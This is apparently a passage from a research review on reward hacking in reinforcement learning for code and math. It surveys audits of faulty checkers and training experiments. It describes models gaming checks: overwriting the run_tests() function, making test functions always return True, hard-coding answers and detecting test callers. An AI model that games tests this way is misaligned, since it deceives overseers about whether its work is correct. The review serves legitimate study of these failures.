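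Outer alignment concerns the reward, so Harry's case alone can't show that a training reward was faulty. The model might have learned to delete tests because a checker rewarded it for doing so, or it might have picked up the habit from training in which deleting tests was never rewarded. A better prompt also can't repair a bad reward. If the developers added "don't cheat" to the median prompt but kept the same three visible tests, a lookup table would still get a reward of 1, and GRPO would reinforce ignoring the instruction.

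### Rewards as tools

Alex Turner thinks asking whether a reward matches what people want is a mistake. His essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want, training on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He regards a reward as a tool for shaping a network, like a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for lifting its front paws, which isn't the goal but helps the dog learn to stand. Similarly, nobody wants a function that passes only half its tests, but giving it partial credit may help a model learn to write one that passes them all.

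Turner also argues that a model that did adopt its training objective as its goal would be dangerous. An AI that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans doesn't care about diamonds, and it has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. Similarly, RLVR with the repaired median checker can't distinguish a model disposed to write correct functions from one disposed to write whatever the grader accepts. The developers hope for the first model, but the second is more faithful to the reward.

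If Turner is right, whether a checker is outer aligned matters much less than what the model learns from the particular rewards it gets on particular tasks. Optimal policies that training never reaches would be irrelevant, so Hubinger's test and the theorem about unhackable proxies would lose most of their relevance too. False positives that occur in training would still matter, because each one reinforces whatever produced it. Even a reward that was never wrong wouldn't guarantee an aligned model, since a model can learn something unintended from correct grades.

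Turner reports that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the usual view, that training optimizes a network for reward, to Newtonian mechanics. In this comparison, Turner's own view is like quantum mechanics, more accurate but harder to reason with. For long RLVR runs, the Newtonian view is a useful approximation on the training tasks, because thousands of steps tend to make whatever the checker accepts more common. It is much less useful for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. Turner considers predictably controlling how an AI generalizes to be the bottleneck problem of alignment, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. But developers can already measure how often a checker rewards wrong solutions.

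## How often do checkers misjudge solutions?

Researchers audit a checker by collecting solutions, judging them by a stricter standard than the checker uses, and comparing the verdicts. The results vary widely, partly because some audits measure how many passing solutions are wrong, while others measure how many tasks have tests that an attacker can fool. These numbers can differ greatly because a model trying to fix a bug may never write the patches an attacker would.

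### Contest programs

Programming contests are fairly easy to audit because the contest sites have their own thorough tests. The public datasets used for training often have weaker tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of coding problems, are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass in CodeContests, a later collection, are correct but too slow for the contest's own tests.

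Both figures seem to come from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which used a small sample. The researchers picked 50 problems per dataset that a one-billion-parameter model had solved, and read one passing solution to each. The model had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass the tests. The 46% includes both wrong and slow programs. Only 4% were wrong, so about 42% were correct but slow. The share of wrong programs was 62% before the team generated extra tests and dropped problems with too few.

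He and colleagues' own measurements are more informative. They had models write programs for 1,253 contest problems and used the contests' official tests or online judges to find out which were correct. They then ran the same programs against the tests in TACO, another public dataset. This table gives the share of programs passing TACO's tests that were really correct:

| Difficulty | Written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Written by GPT-4o |
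|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 76% | 97% |
| 3 | 54% | 91% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 63% |

The tests were the same for both models, but on the hardest problems, a passing program was about three and a half times as likely to be correct if GPT-4o, the stronger model, had written it.

### Why difficulty matters

Much of this pattern could be simple arithmetic, like that of the rare trick that did little harm on easy problems and a lot on hard ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right solution and a share a of the wrong ones. Then

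share of rewarded solutions that are wrong = a(1 − p) / (p + a(1 − p))

Suppose a, the share of wrong solutions that the checker passes, stays at 5% however often the model succeeds. If the model solves half its attempts, 100 attempts produce 50 right solutions and 2.5 wrong ones that pass, so 4.8% of the rewarded solutions are wrong. If it solves only 5%, there are 5 right solutions and 4.75 wrong ones that pass, so 48.7% of the rewarded solutions are wrong. At a success rate of 1%, 83% of them are wrong.

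Developers who filter problems by pass rate avoid the worst cases, but the rate they measure includes wrong solutions that passed. The usual lower limit is a measured rate of 20%. With this checker, that means about 16% of the model's attempts are correct and 21% of the rewarded solutions are wrong. That error rate is far below half, but the developers have to leave out the hardest problems until the model improves.

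The assumption that a stays at 5% may be too optimistic, because mistakes on hard problems can be harder to catch. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program is fast on random trees, which are usually shallow, and runs out of time only on a tree that is one long chain. Random tests would almost never include such a tree.

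### Patches to real software

Bug fixes in real software have no official judge. SWE-bench, the best-known collection of such tasks, gives a model a bug report from an open-source project and grades its patch with the tests from the original fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers screened for quality.

Rajan (2026) attacked 49 training environments in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan gave an attacker model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, known as the reference patch, and had it propose patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the tests on these patches and compared those that passed with the reference patch, first as text and then by running both on a set of inputs. A task counts as hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the reference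 patch on any of these inputs. One such patch checked whether particular test functions were calling it, and changed its behaviour only for them.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable turned out to pass only with the reference fix. In R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks that Rajan could test were hackable.

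These rates overstate the problem in some ways. A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates on SWE-bench Verified to 8.2% and 21.8%. A policy in training also wouldn't see the reference patch. When Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix. The model may have memorized some of these, but Rajan also points out that when a fix is small, the shortest passing patch is often the fix itself.

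Rajan also looked at patches from models that nobody had asked to cheat. SWE-smith, a public dataset, includes patches that passed their tests and that its developers used to fine-tune an open coding model. Rajan examined 873 whose text differed from the reference fix. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4% for similar data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a newer set from NVIDIA. One wrong fix removed security checks from a login service. Another checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers. No person labelled any of these cases, and a second model that reviewed the SWE-smith patches judged 32 more of them wrong.

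*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. A model reads the task and a patch that passed the task's tests, then writes new tests for requirements the patch may have missed. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and another model agrees that the task requires what the test checks. Of 4,487 passing patches from frontier models, 34.4% failed at least one such test. One task's original tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. A patch passed them by cutting off the end of the data, which made it unreadable.

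The rate varied widely between benchmarks. It was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 7.8% that *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites from an earlier study of three systems. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its tests by hand to avoid weak ones.

Rajan audited DeepSWE too, and confirmed only 12 wrong patches out of 1,344, or 0.9%. The audits used different models and patches, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a wrong patch. About 40% of the patches Rajan examined gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement. Two reviewing models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. Rajan calls 0.9% a lower bound. The true rate could be well above that and still well below 43.5%, and narrowing the range would take careful human review.

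### Tests that reject good patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that reject correct solutions. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they required extra features. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any fix that didn't use that name failed.

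OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500. In training, tests like these could reinforce recall as well as reject good solutions, because a model can pass them by remembering the original fix. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 recall a parameter that the task didn't state from a project's release notes.

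OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repair effort in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Rajan then tried to pass 100 of the remaining 642 tasks with wrong patches and succeeded on 23. One of these patches was a lookup table of the 16 queries in the tests.

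Adding tests can also replace false positives with false negatives. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by covering more of the changed code and by writing wrong patches for the new tests to catch. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team first had to revise or remove new tests that were tied to details of the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks. The revised tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. Some of the rejected patches may still be valid alternatives.

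### Answers in mathematics

Unlike unit tests, answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used matchers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder set of problems. For instance, a matcher may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer as the main cause of such errors.

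In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and tested four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. A full stop or a line break at the end was a common reason for rejection. Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures aren't error rates for a training run.

Xin also found a false positive that would not have shown up in an average. One checker accepted answers within 0.01% of the correct one, to allow for rounding, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It made the same off-by-one mistake for every larger answer on which it gave a verdict, but rejected all off-by-one answers when the correct answer was smaller.

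False negatives in mathematics seem fairly harmless for alignment, since they mostly train a model to write answers in the form the matcher accepts. However, Huang and colleagues found that matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because the problems only those models could solve tended to have answers that were harder to match.

One remedy is to have a language model grade the answers that the matcher rejects. Such graders recognize more equivalent forms, but some are easy to fool. In a comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi on 500 of the MATH competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

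Huang and colleagues tried to fool graders with answers that contained no solution. A grader based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted meaningless symbols, such as a single opening brace, about 30% of the time. A much larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them 0.4% of the time. Small graders trained to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning also resisted nearly all the attacks.

All these rates count a correct final answer as a correct solution. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, also looked at the working. They studied a small model trained only on whether its final answers were correct, and found many correct answers with unsound derivations. One of their illustrations is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. They use the term "miracle step" for a sudden jump to the correct answer from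 working that doesn't lead to it.

The model often seems to have known the answer already. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. By comparison, 64 different blind guesses among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some answers. An answer matcher can rule out blind luck fairly well, but it can't distinguish a memorized answer from a derived one.

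Stronger models had the same problem less often. Mang and colleagues tested several on 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers had come from faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's was unsound in 12 of its 25. These rates would presumably be lower on ordinary questions.

### From an audit to a training run

Unlike an attacker, a policy in training usually can't see the hidden tests and isn't told to look for weaknesses. But it makes far more attempts than most auditors can make, and unlike a fixed collection of solutions, it improves, which can change the checker's error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

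An audit can also find a weakness that a policy never uses. One small grader in Huang and colleagues' study accepted meaningless symbols in about 24% of their attacks. But they saw no reward hacking when they trained a policy with that grader as part of the checker. They suspect the policy was too weak to exploit the flaw.

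## Does training exploit a checker's mistakes?

A checker's mistake affects training only if the policy produces the solutions that trigger it. Once that happens, GRPO can amplify the mistake quickly.

Suppose a policy can't solve a problem correctly but writes an exploit in 1% of its attempts. With eight attempts per group, 92.3% of groups contain no exploit and provide no training signal. The other 7.7% nearly always contain exactly one exploit, which gets an advantage of +2.65. The policy never produces a correct solution, so every update from this problem makes the exploit more common. Once the policy writes it in 5% of attempts, it appears in 34% of groups.

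The effect is weaker on problems the policy can solve. If a group contains four correct solutions and one exploit, each of the five gets an advantage of only +0.77, and the correct solutions together get four times as much reinforcement as the exploit.

We can't tell from this arithmetic whether a policy will ever write the exploit, or whether an exploit learned on one problem will spread to others. Researchers have run training experiments to find out, with very different results.

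### Random errors and persistent ones

Many studies simulate a faulty checker by randomly reversing some verdicts. With 20% reversed, correct solutions pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so a correct solution earns 0.6 more on average than a wrong one, compared with 1 under a perfect checker. The wrong solutions that pass by luck have nothing in common, so their effects on the policy mostly cancel out over many groups. But a lookup table that passes three visible tests will pass them every time, so the effects of rewarding it don't cancel out.

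*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this idea into a theory. It defines J as the share of correct solutions that pass minus the share of wrong solutions that pass. While J is above zero, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it. At zero the model learns nothing useful, and below zero it gets worse. The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 programming problems. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning still leaves the model less capable. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 20.8% of test problems after training with a correct checker. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

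In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) sometimes reversed every test result in a group of solutions at once, which turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which still has the right sign as long as p is below one half.

Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems after training with correct tests on 374 simple Python problems from the MBPP collection. Reversing the test results for whole groups of solutions during training changed the score by at most one percentage point when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and lowered it by two points at 30%. These estimates are rough, and the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. Reversing results for individual solutions seemed to do more harm, since this scrambles the comparison within a group.

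Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem appeared in training, and they note that this doesn't represent mistakes a checker makes consistently. They also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The two models differed in both how often they erred and what they got wrong, so this comparison can't separate the effect of error rate from that of error type.

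In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors by building specific faults into a correct checker. They trained two open models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% after training with the correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker.

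The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. Its accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer now passed, so it had little left to learn from. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up the output. The sum above comes to 79.637, but one model gave −33.054.

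Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how common the phrase was before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, rewarding a common one led to collapse, while rare ones mostly died out. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

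A checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed training. One checker accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a certain amount, and the model's accuracy levelled off. Another accepted such errors in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced a worse model.

Persistent false negatives were usually less harmful. When a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

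These results show that a policy can still learn the task when the checker makes many random errors, but even a rare error can ruin training if the policy can trigger it reliably.

### Weak tests that did little damage

Egashira and colleagues invented the faults in their checker. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) instead used faults found in existing tests, an experiment that Rajan had called for in an audit.

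Zhang trained pairs of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings and amount of computation. Zhang graded one model in each pair with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 tests per task from an extended version called MBPP+. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. Before the main experiment, Zhang preregistered the analysis and set 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable drop on new tasks.

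In the main comparison, the model trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on new tasks. The statistical upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. But training improved both models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the two sets of new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable share of that gain.

The weak tests rewarded wrong code, raising the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the stronger tests. But the share of false positives among rewarded solutions showed no clear trend during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

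Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from these runs and found that 47.6% were wrong programs. The rest had other causes, such as extra tests that rejected correct code. In two other model families, 45% and 63% of the false positives were wrong programs.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The models wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. In the most persistent case, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another, and a search for known hacking tricks found none.

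This is surprising because in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing solution, every passing solution was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong code in those groups. Zhang extended the experiment to 800 steps in two model families and still found no growth. The result for one family is weak because the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking and had difficulty. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. They trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one typical run, the gap between the reward from the exploitable checker and the reward from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. This gap overstates the hacking, because many of the apparent hacks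 were genuine attempts at a solution whose bugs the weak tests missed. The models did learn to hack when prompted to, so they were capable of it but seldom did it in ordinary attempts.

### Exploits that took over

In *Steering RL Training*, a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-4B, easily learned to hack. The researchers trained it on LeetCode problems, which resemble programming-interview questions. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that writing its own function with that name would replace the real tests.

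Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its solutions. With 256 solutions per training step, that is about one every four steps. But in every run the researchers observed, hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of the model's solutions to evaluation problems passed only the tests the model had written itself. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. A model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

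The researchers argue that a developer could accidentally create this loophole in a real training run just by defining the tests in code that runs before the model's solution.

A checker can be just as exploitable when the model has no access to it. In the train puzzles of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, the ordinary checker accepts a list of labels instead of a rule because it tests answers only on the trains in the puzzle. A stricter checker first renames every train and car, so a list of the old names fails, while a rule about red cars still works.

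The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. The copy trained with the ordinary checker improved on both checkers' scores until about step 250. After that, its score from the ordinary checker kept rising while its score from the stricter one levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap. The researchers did only one run per checker, but the runs were otherwise the same, so the difference is good evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcut.

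Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a checker can produce widespread hacking or almost none, depending on what the model learned beforehand. In their task, the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test file. They trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack.

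They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and trained them with reinforcement learning again. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the about 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated, for example by making the test function always return True. After fine-tuning, the six models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

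When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the model could still edit the tests. Byrnes's standard counts how often the reward goes to the wrong behaviour, so by that standard the same checker had almost no outer failures in this run but many in the run that kept the cheating examples. Those few examples were in the data because the researchers had relied on the same checker to select it.

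### Why do the results differ?

One cause researchers have tested is that honest solutions earn too little reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models with three to four billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function. Both models tried this from the start but mostly failed, because their code couldn't pass even the tests they had written. They then attempted honest solutions for about 15 steps but solved few problems. When they returned to rewriting the tests, they wrote functions that printed results without checking them, and hacking became their main strategy.

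Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B still turned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models. This is consistent with GRPO's arithmetic, which reinforces an exploit most strongly when no other attempt passes.

The training set-up also affects how soon hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and measured when hacking first reached half of all solutions. A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner. Hacking could take over earlier when the model made more attempts per problem, probably because it had more chances to find an exploit. For example, an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts will turn up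 in 15% of groups of 16 attempts but in 47% of groups of 64. Hacking also tended to take over earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, when honest solutions are too rare to compete.

Another possible cause is the kind of mistake the checker makes. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, the prompt included some example tests, and any program that passed them got full reward. Among the solutions that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually became dominant. One such solution stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size.

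This may explain why Zhang's false positives didn't grow. Hard-coding works on many problems, so learning it on one can make the model use it on others. An ordinary bug usually earns reward only on the task whose tests miss it. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by training the same model twice on the same tasks, with equal numbers of false positives that come from unrelated bugs in one run and from a shared trick in the other.

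A model's existing tendencies also affect whether it exploits a checker's mistakes. The experiment with the filtered fine-tuning data shows this for Qwen2.5-7B. EleutherAI found a similar difference between model families after fine-tuning them on 371 examples of exploits. When asked to look for new kinds of exploit, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. GPT-OSS was therefore more inclined to use exploits, although both models were about equally able to find them. The experiment doesn't show what in their earlier training caused this.

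Models may be more likely to learn shortcuts when they train longer. In the train puzzles, shortcuts appeared only after about 250 steps. The released model Olmo 3 32B used none in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used them in 13. But false positives in Zhang's experiments didn't increase even when the runs were twice as long. These controlled experiments were all far shorter than R1-Zero's training, so they don't show how ordinary test flaws affect a run of that length.

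Model size alone can't explain the results. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests within 100 steps, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models from the same family barely learned to hack in EleutherAI's experiments. In *Countdown-Code*, larger models tended to hack more after fine-tuning. But on OpenAI's train puzzles, the smaller GPT-5 nano used shortcuts in 368 of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-5 in only 4. The loopholes differed between these studies, and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

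It is also hard to know how far the findings apply to the largest training runs. Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that work on real code bases. The evidence on these checkers comes from audits such as Rajan's, which show that wrong patches can pass but don't show how often training would reinforce them.

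## Can a pass/fail checker say how a task should be done?

Even a checker with no false positives or false negatives would test only whether the result is right. People who set a task usually also care how the model does it, and they leave most of these preferences unstated. Some are about the finished work, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code. Others are about the steps the model took, and no reward computed from the result alone can account for those.

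### Two routes to the same patch

A coding agent works in steps. It opens files, runs commands and edits code, and each action changes the state of its workspace. A whole attempt is a sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where each s is a state, each a is an action, and s_T is the state when the agent stops. An outcome reward depends only on that last state:

R(τ) = f(s_T)

If two attempts, τ and τ′, end in the same state, f has the same input both times, so R(τ) = R(τ′). A better checker can distinguish more final states, but it still can't tell which route led to a given state.

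Rewards from unit tests usually fit this definition. Alibaba's Qwen team explains in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that the tests for bug-fixing tasks evaluate only the code the agent leaves behind.

Suppose a project's median function returns the upper of the two middle numbers when a list has even length, so [4, 1, 3, 2] gives 3 instead of 2.5. In one attempt, the model runs the function on this list, finds the faulty line, and changes it to average the two middle numbers. In another, it searches the project's later history for the developers' fix and pastes it in. The two patches are identical, so neither a test nor a human reviewer who sees only the patch can tell them apart.

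The developers should care where a fix came from, even though a user who gets a working median function may not. The released model will face bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and practice at copying won't help it with those.

Although the two attempts earn the same reward, training can still favour one route over the other. Suppose a share p of all attempts passes, and attempts by a particular route pass with probability q. From Mroueh's formulas, that route's average advantage is approximately

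q√((1−p)/p) − (1−q)√(p/(1−p)) = (q − p) / √(p(1−p))

GRPO therefore reinforces any route that passes more often than the policy's average. Suppose the policy debugs in 90% of its attempts, and 40% of those pass. It copies in the other 10%, and 95% of those pass. Overall, 45.5% of attempts pass. Copying has an average advantage of +0.99 and debugging has −0.11, so copying becomes more common even though the checker has made no mistakes.

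The Qwen team's data show a milder version of this. About 60% of one model's attempts at training tasks passed, compared with 72% of those in which it retrieved an existing solution. By the formula, retrieval would have an average advantage of about +0.25. This estimate is rough, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and the model may have looked for solutions mainly on easier ones. Other shortcuts didn't raise the pass rate. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, in environments that the team had already secured against some leaks.

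### Maintainability and scope

Poor code quality is visible in the final patch, so a reward could in principle depend on it. Unit tests miss it because they check only what the code does when it runs.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark built by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The task was to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

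METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how often such problems would stop a project from accepting a patch. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR scaled the models' results to allow for this strictness and still found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

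A correct checker would also have rejected some of these patches. Some maintainers objected that a patch didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which means the tests had wrongly accepted it. Others objected only to code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. METR found that Claude 4 Opus was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at writing patches that maintainers would merge, but many more of its failures were patches that passed the tests and fell short only on quality. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems, and notes that the models had no chance to respond to feedback.

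Merge rates on GitHub look better. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of the changes that coding agents proposed, and the rate ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. But these changes included easier work than METR's bug fixes, such as documentation changes, which projects merged 84% of the time, compared with 64% for fixes.

Merging doesn't prove that the code was good, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, and some of the fixes presumably repaired ordinary bugs that better tests would have caught.

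Unnecessary edits also pass as long as they don't break anything the tests cover. A patch that repairs the median function and reformats 40 other files still passes, and a reviewer then has to read all 41 files. Side effects outside the project are even harder to see. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the agent's work in a fresh environment, copying over only the part of the project that the agent was allowed to edit. This stops the agent from tampering with the tests, but if the agent had deleted files elsewhere on its machine, the grader would have no trace of it.

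### Security

Researchers can measure security separately by testing the same code twice, once for function and once against attacks. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and left security out of the instructions. Six frontier models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1% of the tasks.

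In one task, models had to rebuild a service that imports data files. Kimi K3's version passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read the files with a library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of objects the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

Ordinary code is probably less vulnerable than these results suggest, because Wu and colleagues chose features that human programmers had once got wrong and favoured the harder ones. The differences between kinds of vulnerability are more informative. The models produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, which careful programmers prevent with routine checks, but in less than 1% when the danger was revealing private information. Preventing that requires a policy on who may see which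 data, and the instructions didn't contain one.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to every task, asking for secure code. The share of working, secure code rose by 16 to 22 points for three of the four models they retested, and by about one point for the fourth. Functional pass rates changed by at most 3.2 points. So three of the models could write secure code more often than they did unprompted. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may partly explain this gap, but they didn't test this.

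Asking for security reduced performance more in an earlier study. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agent tested, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57% of 186 feature requests but only 11.8% securely. Prompting agents to consider specific security risks lowered the share of tasks they solved by 7 percentage points. The prompts and models differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which of them explains the smaller drop in the later one.

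### The reasoning behind a correct answer

In mathematics, an answer matcher checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found earns the same reward as one reached by a valid derivation.

Outcome rewards could still encourage sound reasoning indirectly. The formula for routes applies to reasoning too, so if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, GRPO will tend to reinforce it. This argument is convincing when a model has to work out the answer, but has little force when the model can get it some other way.

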